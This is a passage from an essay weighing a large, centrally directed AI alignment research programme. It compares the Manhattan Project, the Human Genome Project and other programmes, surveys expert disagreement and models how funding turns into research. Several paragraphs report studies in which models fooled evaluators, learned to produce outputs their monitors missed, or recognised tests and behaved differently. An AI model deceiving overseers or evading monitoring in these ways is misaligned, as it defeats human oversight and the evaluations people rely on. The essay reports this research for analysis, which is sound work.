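- **Electromagnetic separation:** sending a beam of charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more.
- **The reactor:** making plutonium from uranium-238.

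Expert opinion was a poor guide to which of the four methods of making bomb material would work. In July 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other three. Four months later the American committee called diffusion and the centrifuge "definitely adequate". In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders could not tell which method was most promising, so they recommended developing all four as fast as possible. By that autumn the electromagnetic method was ahead, and they considered pursuing it alone until James Conant, the president of Harvard, talked them out of it. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose test machines kept failing from vibration. They moved the other three straight to full-scale construction, though they later agreed to build only a smaller electromagnetic plant. Following the British advice would have left the project without plutonium,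 which was used in both the Trinity device and the Nagasaki bomb.

The managers also combined methods, which is Lenfle's main interest in the case. In 1944 they added a fifth process, thermal diffusion, which an earlier committee had judged not worth pursuing. A $16 million plant used it to enrich uranium slightly before the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants enriched it further. The process would not have produced a bomb on its own, but it made the other plants more productive.

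Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, later turned this practice into a theory. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that developing several options in parallel makes sense when no one knows enough to choose with confidence and there is too little time to try them in turn. He thought it better to do more background research first if time is not pressing. RAND's work also suggested that the value of extra options falls quickly after three or four.

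A large alignment programme could therefore have one director and still support rival approaches. But the management literature's definition of parallel development requires that success on any one route would complete the task. Groves met that condition because enriched uranium was equally useful whichever plant it came from, and he could compare the plants by their output. A director of alignment research could fund interpretability and several other approaches side by side, but would find it much harder to decide which to drop if their supporters disagreed about what a solution has to achieve.

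### Five differences from AI, and which apply to alignment

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) compares the atomic bomb project with efforts to build AI. Because the paper dates from 2019 and is not about making AI safe, each difference needs to be checked again for alignment.

Martin and Halina first argue that the hard science was done before the bomb project began, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. Alignment has this problem at least as badly, because researchers have no accepted theory of how training gives a system one goal instead of another. Martin and Halina's warning that crash funding is riskier when the principles are in flux therefore applies directly. They overstate how complete the physics was, since plutonium chemistry was almost entirely new. Alignment researchers would not need a finished theory either,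 but they would need enough theory to know what to measure.

Martin and Halina also point out that the bomb was a narrow technical problem with an obvious test, while people do not agree on how they would recognise general AI. This is the most serious of the five for alignment, because a system with the wrong goal can still pass its tests, so a failed project might look successful for some time. Some parts of AI safety are much better defined, such as protecting model weights from theft. Martin and Halina describe narrow AI as many separate projects, each to be judged on its own, and these parts of safety could be treated the same way. A funder could give several of them large budgets without settling the argument about alignment.

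Gathering the experts is a more practical obstacle. Refugees from Nazi Europe had joined a strong young generation of American physicists, and the war let the government bring almost all of them into one effort. Today's AI experts work for competing companies. The compulsion Hammond proposes or the alignment institute's competitive wages might bring some of them together, so this difference is more a reason to expect high costs than to give up.

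The two remaining differences have narrowed since 2019. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project was near the Manhattan Project's budget, which they put at about $30 billion. OpenAI's spending for 2026 alone is well over twice that. Their point that governments rarely fund science on such a scale in peacetime holds up better. They also thought that worries about AI did not match the fear of a Nazi bomb, but the survey that Jones relied on suggests that a good many AI researchers see a threat on that scale. AI researchers still lack the shared urgency of the wartime physicists, who feared the same enemy and were working on the same device.

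Martin and Halina end with a similarity between the Manhattan Project and an alignment project. The physicists built the bomb but had little say in its use. In the Franck Report, a group of them in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and predicted much of the arms race that followed, but officials used it anyway. Researchers in a successful alignment project could also have little say in how their work is used, because a method for making AI systems pursue their developers' goals would not determine who the developers are or what they want.

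### Four other programmes

The **Human Genome Project**, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its American planners budgeted about $3 billion over 15 years, and the international consortium finished two years early. Biologists were divided over the project in the 1980s, and many feared it would take money from small laboratories. Support grew after a National Research Council committee recommended in 1988 that the project begin by mapping the chromosomes and improving sequencing methods, and leave most of the sequencing until later.

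The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs to empower early-career researchers, not fund moon shots*, an opinion piece that is generally hostile to such projects, calls the Human Genome Project arguably a huge success. It explains that many biologists thought the sequence would be valuable and that someone would collect it eventually, so it was better to do it quickly and efficiently. The work also suited a large consortium because laboratories in several countries could sequence different stretches of DNA, and anyone could check the accuracy of the results. The consortium delivered the sequence it had promised, though the cures that some people had hoped for mostly did not follow.

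Europe's Human Brain Project started in 2013 with plans to spend about €1 billion over ten years, and its best-known aim was to simulate the human brain on a computer. In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter that several hundred people eventually signed. They objected that the project's approach was too narrow and its management too closed, and threatened to boycott it unless the Commission made changes. After mediation, the project changed its governance and put more effort into brain atlases and shared computing tools.

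The Human Brain Project did not simulate the human brain. The Transmitter puts the cost at €600 million and says that most neuroscientists would not consider the promise fulfilled, though the project had some valuable results. Both this project and the genome project divided their fields. Biologists mostly argued about whether the sequence was worth the money, while many neuroscientists doubted that they could learn anything from a simulation built on such incomplete knowledge.

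Japan's **Fifth Generation** project was a state programme to leap ahead in AI. Between 1982 and 1992 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent about $400 million trying to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The organisers committed at the start to logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine derives the consequences, and to specially designed parallel hardware. The engineers built working parallel machines, but these never reasoned or conversed as planned, and few companies wanted them because ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly. Modern AI came from neural networks, which the project had left to others. People inside the programme largely agreed with each other, but only because the organisers had built it around people who shared one view. The American reply, Strategic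 Computing, cost about $1 billion over a similar period and also fell well short of machine intelligence.

OpenAI's **Superalignment** team is the closest precedent in subject, though it was much smaller than a Manhattan-style project. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it.

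In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, and on language tasks they could get it to perform at about the level of GPT-3.5. This was progress on a measurable question, but it could not show whether the method would work for a system that outperformed its human supervisors. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. On his account, the team collapsed because of the company's priorities, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether the research plan would have worked.

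In the table, "settled theory" means researchers knew the main principles at the start. "Wanted product" means the people the programme depended on for support agreed on the value of what it would deliver. The scores are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Programme | Settled theory | Testable goal | Divisible work | Wanted product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in wartime | Working bombs in three years |
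| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | By most, after a dispute | Finished early |
| Human Brain Project | No | Weak | Partly | No | Missed its main aim, left useful tools |
| Fifth Generation | For the software, not for intelligence | Partly | Yes | By the ministry, less by industry | Working machines that few adopted |
| Superalignment | No | Partly | Partly | In public, less so in the budget | Dissolved within a year |

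### How much five cases can show

The pattern is neat partly because these are famous cases with known outcomes. The Human Brain Project's goal, for example, is easy to recognise as vague in hindsight. The four conditions also tend to occur together, since researchers with a settled theory usually find it easier to define a test and divide up the work. Five cases therefore cannot show which condition matters most.

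Meeting these conditions does not guarantee success. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, had a strong theoretical basis and work that could be divided among teams, and physicists could have tested whether it worked. Congress cancelled it in 1993, when its estimated cost had reached about $12 billion. A programme can also miss its stated aim and still be worth the money if it produces good enough tools.

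Single cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims than for proving them. The Manhattan Project showed that central direction does not require agreement on a method, and the genome project showed that a big programme can succeed even if the field is not united beforehand. The Fifth Generation project showed that a clear plan and steady funding do not guarantee success.

The history of the bomb itself gives advocates of a large project their strongest comparison. German scientists discovered fission and Germany had excellent physicists, yet by Gosling's account they were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, because the government never produced a coherent strategy. Britain made important theoretical contributions but lacked the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival. All three countries could draw on much the same published physics,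 but only the United States combined it with enough money and direction. American factories were also safe from bombing, so the comparison is imperfect. It is still good evidence that scale and direction can determine whether a project succeeds once the theory is in place, but not of what they achieve before then.

### A project that starts late

van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, accepts both halves of that argument. He imagines a project that begins late, when leading AI scientists and decision-makers have realised that some laboratory will build AGI within months or years and that the result will probably be catastrophic without a special effort. The project has tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. It also inherits a small set of concepts, theories and tools that together give a rough plan for building an aligned system.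 He does not claim that this is likely, or even desirable. He works backwards from it to ask what research would have to come first.

Van Merwijk thought a Manhattan-style project for AI safety would have failed in the conditions of 2022. He thought that few top AI scientists would have wanted to join, that there was no plan to follow, and that even very large sums would not have made up for the lack of a common understanding of the problem. He also doubted that 40 highly motivated leading scientists could solve alignment in a few years, because conceptual progress is hard to divide among many people. One reader replied that the theory of the atomic bomb was much more advanced in 1942 than the theory of aligned AGI, and van Merwijk said this seemed overwhelmingly true.

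The first of those obstacles has shrunk. A year after van Merwijk wrote, one of the best-known scientists in the field was leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, so leading scientists will now take on the work. It is much less clear whether researchers are any closer to a shared plan. Van Merwijk recommends two kinds of research. One would make the danger clearer and more specific, so that top scientists can agree on what they are trying to prevent. The other would narrow the possible approaches to one that a large team could develop quickly. Small groups can do much of this work, so a funder could support many independent researchers now in the hope of making a large project possible later.

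It is hard to know when to switch to large-scale funding. In 1941 Bush asked for repeated reviews to help him decide. Reports in May and July disappointed him because they offered no prospect of early military use. Then he saw the British committee's draft, which gave a specific design and a critical mass of about ten kilograms, and in November the American committee broadly confirmed it. Funding grew as the evidence improved, from $6,000 in early 1940 to about $85 million in the budget proposed for 1943 and $500 million in December 1942. A funder of alignment research could commission similar reviews and keep a large reserve ready for a favourable one, but a company might build AGI before the reviewers are satisfied.

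## What alignment researchers disagree about

Reviews like the ones Bush commissioned help a funder only if the reviewers accept the same evidence, and alignment researchers often don't. They disagree about what the problem is, which methods could solve it, what evidence would show that a method works, and whether anyone can solve it before AI systems become too capable to control.

A central programme can handle disagreement about methods by running rival teams, as Groves did, but if researchers disagreed about evidence, its director would be unable to choose between the teams. Researchers who disagree about the problem want different products, so a funder who supports them all is running separate programmes with separate goals. Disagreement about how much time is left mostly affects whether people want a large research programme at all. Someone who thinks research can't succeed in time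 will want governments to halt AI development, and someone who expects to have decades may prefer patient theoretical work to a crash effort.

### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, are among the most pessimistic. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the field to alchemy in a chapter titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. In an online supplement, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they argue that even if safety researchers at AI companies have half a dozen plans, that doesn't mean at least one will probably work. Alchemists in the year 1100 could have offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, and every one would have failed because the task requires atomic physics.

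Funding several approaches protects a funder only if they would fail for different reasons. If they would all fail because nobody understands how an AI system's goals form, a hundred independent grants are no safer than a central programme that backs a single approach.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that researchers will recognise signs of trouble. Their example is the *Titan*, a tourist submersible whose hull carried sensors to warn of damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to interpret the reading, so it kept diving. In June 2023 the *Titan* imploded, killing everyone aboard. Similarly, AI researchers can sometimes induce current systems in laboratory experiments to try to kill their operators, but they can't tell how much of this is role-play.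 Most engineers learn to read warning signs from repeated failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure with a superintelligent system would be the last. They want an international halt to the development of such systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use rabies as an example in their supplement, but it partly undercuts their argument. They are right that doctors who believed in the four humours could not have cured the disease. But Louis Pasteur had a working vaccine in 1885, before anyone had identified a virus. The germ theory of disease was enough to guide him, and he could test the vaccine on dogs first. A field can therefore succeed with a partial theory if its tests are informative. In alignment, tests on today's AI systems are informative only if those systems are similar enough to later ones.

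John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, puts more of the blame on how the field selects its people. In a December 2024 post, he compared most alignment researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that they work on problems they can make progress on and neglect the ones that will determine whether humanity survives. Newcomers who attempt the hardest part of the problem will probably have little to show for it after a year or two, and may run out of money or give up, while those who pick something easier get results that lead to grants and jobs. Over time, the people doing easier work come to dominate the field and help decide who joins it.

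Wentworth made a similar criticism of AI control, the kind of work Redwood Research does, such as having a weaker but trusted model check a stronger one's output. He thinks this guards against the less likely disaster, in which an early system deliberately sabotages its developers. He worries more that such a system will produce convincing but wrong alignment research, and that people will rely on that research to build something far more powerful. Because the researchers disagree about what they are trying to prevent, experiments on control methods alone could not settle the matter.

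If Wentworth is right, more money through the existing channels would fund more of the same work, and agreement among researchers would partly reflect who had stayed in the field. But his post largely assumed that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, so it is better at explaining how that could happen than at showing that it has. Tractable problems can also lead to important ones, as when Fermi used small graphite structures to learn whether a large reactor would work.

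Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in March 2023 that alignment research was in a bad state, but he thought effort could fix it. He estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning, and said hardly any of the 300 had a plausible plan. He was very sceptical of MIRI's abstract theory and doubted that interpretability researchers could reverse-engineer a large model in time. He expected training on human feedback to fail once systems did things that people couldn't judge. He thought the best available plan was to improve human oversight step by step and use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, but he considered it too improvised to be the only plan.

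Aschenbrenner was still optimistic, because he saw alignment as a machine-learning problem that researchers could now test on real models. The lack of progress didn't discourage him, since all the effort put into alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4. He called for billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Later that year he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team.

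He was right that a small effort's failure is weak evidence of how hard a problem is, but it doesn't show that the problem is solvable. The vaccine comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that alignment researchers don't agree on what test would show that an approach works. Vaccine makers had competing designs, but they all accepted that a clinical trial would show which ones worked.

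The AI companies have since adopted much of the plan that Aschenbrenner found too improvised. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published an approach to guarding against a system with the wrong goals. Developers would train the system as well as they could, using AI to help judge its answers, and then monitor it and restrict its access in case the training had failed. DeepMind assumes that AI capabilities will improve without sudden large jumps, so lessons from one generation of models should mostly carry over to the next. OpenAI's Superalignment plan had relied even more heavily on AI help.

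These programmes are attractive because researchers can try their methods on working systems now and drop the ones that fail. A weakness is that the tools increasingly depend on each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by more than 100 contributors, notes that leading developers now use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that their staff may struggle to check the AI overseers.

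### The same experiments, read differently

Much of the disagreement is about what experiments on current models can show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. In other work, researchers penalised models for evading oversight, which reduced the behaviour but sometimes taught models to produce outputs that their monitors missed. Empirical researchers can call such results progress, because someone found the failure with little effort and can now work on a remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares see them as more warning signs that nobody knows how to interpret.

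Researchers can also dispute good results. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. When Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it might be in a test. It did so often enough that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, this awareness has already undermined some existing evaluations, and AI evaluation is still an "immature field". Several approaches might therefore all pass their tests and still fail to align the models.

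### How other sciences measure consensus

Sociologists of science can measure how much researchers in a field agree by comparing the scores that different reviewers give the same paper or grant proposal, tracing who cites whom, or looking at how consistently researchers use the same terms.

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) used citations to measure consensus, so no expert had to judge who was right. They treated the papers on a disputed question as a network linked by citations, and looked for communities of papers that mostly cited one another. As researchers reached a consensus, the divisions between these communities became less important to the structure of the whole network. Their cases included two questions that are now settled, whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does.

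*Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) objected that Shwed and Bearman's method treats a lack of citations as disagreement. Two groups may not cite each other because they study different things, and a scientist may cite a paper to attack it. In their reply, *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman distinguished three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which researchers kept settling questions and moving on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cycle, in which researchers kept returning to the same questions. Research on autism and vaccines was flat, because the scientists were answering irrelevant attacks from outside.

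*Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) compared eight disciplines using the language of their published articles. It found consistent differences between the natural and social sciences in consensus and speed of discovery, though some disciplines did not match their reputations.

No one appears to have published a study that applies these methods to the divisions within alignment research. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that researchers use conflicting definitions of the main terms, so it includes a glossary for its own use, without claiming that others should adopt it. It defines alignment as making an AI system meet its intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis is on behaviour. Some researchers dispute that emphasis because good behaviour can hide the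 wrong goals.

The nearest network study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), covers the divide between AI safety and AI ethics rather than divisions within alignment. It examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to sort papers into safety, which included alignment, and ethics, which included bias and accountability. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half under random pairing. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities. But the boundary is less sharp than it looks from these figures, because 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both sides.

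Safety and ethics researchers disagree about what the problem is, so the study is some evidence that people who see the problem differently end up working separately. It can't show whether Wentworth and a control researcher are further apart than two chemists. It also leaves out work that appears only as preprints or online posts, where much of the argument about alignment takes place.

### What experts say when asked for priorities

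The most detailed survey is *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025). They divided technical research on AI reliability and security, which includes alignment, into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them, about one in ten, did. Respondents scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

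O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, followed by tests of whether models could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and then tests for deception and scheming. Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn ranked last. They also calculated the variance of the ratings, which would be zero if everyone gave the same score and about 2 if the ratings were spread evenly across all five scores.

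| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Average variance | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.44 | 7–8 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 0.45 | 14–15 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 3.38 | 3.43 | 1.92 | 7–8 |
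| Working out a model's internal features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 | 6–7 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 | 12 |

The respondents agreed most about measuring and monitoring AI systems, and least about how to build safe ones. Scores in the last two rows were close to polarised, with some experts giving very high scores and others very low ones. Interpretability appears at both ends of the table because researchers agree that its methods should be tested but are split over the basic research that produces them.

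These numbers are rough. A typical area had about five raters, and the top-ranked area's perfect importance score came from three people. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because too few people had rated them. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so many were probably judging their own field. The tractability question also favours work that produces measurable results within two years, which is Wentworth's complaint. And an area can reduce the risk of a disaster that kills 100 people without doing much to align a superintelligent system.

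The most useful results for a large programme may be the areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability. Most of them are security engineering, such as controlling model access and protecting weights, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million for this kind of work. The list also includes getting a model to reveal what it knows, which is much closer to the core of alignment. Security is disputed too, since data-centre security had one of the highest variances in the survey. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a similar exercise for security alone. Its organisers consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom scored the options at a workshop, and produced lists of the ten most important and ten most cost-effective priorities.

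### Agreement on a list

Joint statements suggest a more united field. The first Singapore meeting, in April 2025, had more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and the second, in May 2026, had a similar number from 13. The 2026 contributors report a high level of agreement on research priorities across companies, countries and institutions. They include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei.

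Part of the agreement comes from how the organisers produced these documents. They drafted a synthesis of existing research agendas, including those of the three American companies, and revised it over several rounds of comments from participants. They aimed to record broad consensus, so they were likely to drop a proposal that divided participants or make it more general. Participants could also support the document without giving anything up, because it covers many topics and no one had to say which should lose funding.

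The agreement among the 2025 contributors commits them to little. Malo Bourgon of MIRI took part alongside employees of the leading AI companies, though his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares think those companies are practising alchemy. A person can agree that evaluation, interpretability and control all deserve research and still believe that the whole list will fall short.

The experts do not claim to agree on whether current research will be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with help from more than 100 experts, calls alignment an open scientific problem and says it remains unclear whether existing research on misalignment will be enough as AI systems become more capable. The Singapore contributors wrote in 2025 that technical solutions are necessary for safe AI but not sufficient. The claim that alignment researchers have little consensus is too broad, because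 they agree fairly well on which topics deserve study and on the value of better measurement. They disagree about which methods would work on much more capable systems and what evidence would prove that they work. A project director would need answers to both questions before committing most of a large budget.

### Disagreement in a young field

Some disagreement is useful while a field is young. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models of scientific communities to show that researchers who share every result at once can converge too quickly on the wrong theory, because a few misleading early results lead everyone to abandon the right one. His example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor found no bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach samples and helped persuade most researchers to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the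 1980s and turned out to be right. If a few stubborn groups had kept working on the bacterial theory, they might have saved decades.

By this reasoning, a funder should worry if alignment researchers all agreed now, before anyone has had to align a system much more capable than people. It would also be reasonable to keep funding some unpopular work, including theory like Resolution's, even though purely theoretical areas did badly in the survey. However, Zollman's argument depends on the groups eventually seeing evidence that makes most of them change their minds. The ulcer researchers could get such evidence by treating patients and following them up.

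It is too early to say whether alignment researchers are settling questions and moving on, like the climate scientists Shwed and Bearman studied, or returning to the same questions without settling them. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that most technical issues in the field were still open and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic. Value alignment is still open six years later, though researchers can now study deception and evaluation awareness in working models, whereas in 2020 they could mostly only speculate about them. To judge when a large central programme would make sense, a funder could pay rival groups to agree in advance on experiments whose results would change their minds. If they couldn't agree on any, that would be a strong reason to wait.

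## How extra money becomes research, and what a field's maturity changes

A funder who decides not to wait still has to guess how much research a bigger budget would buy. Ten times the money rarely buys ten times the results, because some of it raises the pay of people already in the field, new recruits duplicate some of what others are doing, and some of their work is useless. A small model can help show how large these losses could be and which might shrink as a field matures.

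### From budget to results

Suppose a funder spends its whole budget, B, on researchers and pays them all the same wage, w. The number of researchers, L, is then B divided by w. Attracting more people takes higher pay. The supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the number of qualified researchers rises when their pay rises by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, L grows in proportion to w to the power ε, so the wage has to grow as L to the power 1/ε. Multiplying the wage by L gives the budget, and solving for L gives:

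L ∝ B^(ε/(1+ε))

Each additional researcher also adds less than the one before, because people duplicate one another's work and tackle the easiest problems first. Economists often write this as output growing with headcount to a power λ between 0 and 1. Output, Q, then depends on the budget like this:

Q ∝ B^(λε/(1+ε))

The table shows the effect of a tenfold budget when λ is 0.75. The values are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured ε or λ for alignment research.

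| Supply elasticity (ε) | Pay multiplies by | Researchers multiply by | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited supply at current pay | 1 | 10 | 5.6 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, most of the new money goes to higher pay. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling spending adds 23 per cent to progress, which falls between the 13 and 30 per cent implied by the top two rows. The model leaves out computing, and real funders don't pay everyone alike, so it gives only a sense of scale.

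A funder cares about useful output, which is Q times the share of results that other researchers can build on or developers can apply. Jones's effectiveness parameter combines all of these steps with the effect of useful research on the risk itself, which is one reason he had so little evidence for the parameter's value.

### Pay and the supply of researchers

Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the supply of researchers is limited, extra funding can raise their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government spending on research and development (R&D) with the wages of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Wages rose significantly with spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a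 journalist's account of the study, adds that wages did not rise in this way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. This makes a general boom in technical pay a less likely explanation.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of research spending may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because part of the money only raises the pay of existing researchers. Companies without government funding also had to pay their scientists more, so the spending crowded out some private research. A large alignment programme could do the same to small safety groups. It could also make hiring harder for companies building more powerful AI, which the proposal for an alignment institute describes as a benefit.

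Goolsbee's result may not carry over to alignment, because he studied whole professions, such as physics, where training new people takes years. Alignment is a tiny field that can draw researchers from a much larger one, machine learning. Aschenbrenner's 2023 figures were 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 machine-learning researchers, so alignment would have doubled if about one in 330 machine-learning researchers had switched. The supply elasticity of alignment researchers could therefore be well above 1, although potential recruits can earn AI-company salaries elsewhere.

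It also takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to move even a small distance from their usual subject, the economist Kyle Myers found in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). He studied grant competitions in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had chosen the topics in advance. He compared each topic with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. But the scientists who pursued these grants seemed productive enough that their work might more than make up for the extra cost. A machine-learning engineer may find it easier to move than a biologist with a laboratory full of specialised equipment, but Myers's study can't confirm that.

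Over a longer period, a funder can pay to train people as well as hire them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that in innovation policy, US policymakers had subsidised demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would supply more of them.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government raised the NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) treats the episode as a warning for other sciences. Adjusted for consumer prices, the budget grew by 76 per cent in those five years, after growing by 40 per cent in the previous ten. Meanwhile, the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 per cent, and the number of biology postdocs, who work on temporary contracts after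 a doctorate, grew by 18 per cent. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad.

Higher pay probably explains only a little of the gap between money and people. An index of what biomedical researchers pay for staff, equipment and materials rose only about 6 per cent faster than consumer prices, so most of the extra money bought more staff, equipment or materials. Much of it went into larger grants. The average new award rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, while the number of new awards rose by 30 per cent.

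The doubling's effect on results is hard to see. American biomedical laboratories published more papers each year after 1999, but the growth didn't speed up. Biology and medicine's share of US science articles also didn't rise between 1995 and 2005, although they received a larger share of the money for basic research. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling and that a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Some of the work may also have been published after their data ended.

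The clearest harm came after 2003, when the government stopped the increases. By 2007 the NIH's budget, adjusted for inflation, was 6.6 per cent below its 2004 level. The agency made a fifth fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003, although the boom had left more scientists competing for them. Applications for new grants rose from about 18,700 to 22,200, and the success rate fell from 24 to 16 per cent. Scientists responded by writing more proposals, and those who won grants were eventually submitting about two for every award. The NIH's own laboratories lost 9 per cent of their lead scientists.

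Freeman and Van Reenen explain the waste with a model economists use for investment in factories. A field has a stock of working scientists, some of whom leave each year while newly trained ones arrive. Expansion disrupts existing laboratories, and doubling its speed more than doubles the disruption. If disruption grows with the square of the expansion, adding five laboratories in one year causes 25 units of it, while adding one a year for five years causes five. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account of the same research in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that a sharp increase is sometimes preferable but says gradual growth is generally more efficient.

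A deadline is one of those exceptions. The argument for gradual growth assumes that research in year ten is worth about as much as research in year two. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within three years would disagree, and could reasonably accept a good deal of waste to get more work done in time. The waste after the boom is easier to avoid. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding money to each grant for a reserve that the university would use to keep researchers employed when funding levels off.

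AI safety has already had a small boom and bust. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder gave generously to the field in 2022, before the company collapsed that November. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 post, Wentworth wrote that grantmakers, who find and judge projects for funders, had told him for years that they had more money than good projects. Within a month or two he was hearing the opposite. One commenter thought that FTX's money had drawn in people and projects that then had no funder. Some promised grants never arrived, and some organisations left FTX money unspent because they feared having to return it.

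The field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend well in a given period, can therefore look smaller than the available money one year and larger the next. Much of the money promised since then is in Anthropic shares, whose value can fall quickly, so reserves would be useful too.

### What research grants add

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed out. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* explains that this design controls for project quality, because projects just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

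The unsuccessful applicants kept working, many probably with money from elsewhere, so this apparently poor return reflects only what one more NIH grant does for a scientist who has other options. It doesn't show what would happen if all funders increased or cut their spending. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* instead looked at academic chemistry across universities and found that funding had a strong positive effect on output.

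Other comparisons of grant winners and losers give mixed results. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) looked at 190 Russian medical researchers and found no difference in publications or citations between the 46 who won grants and the rest.

Grant size matters more directly to the choice between one large programme and many small ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, all with grants from the country's main science council. They modelled a researcher's impact as proportional to funding to the power b, so a b below 1 means that impact per dollar falls as grants grow. They measured impact in four ways:

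| Measure | Animal biology (b) | Chemistry (b) | Ecology and evolution (b) |
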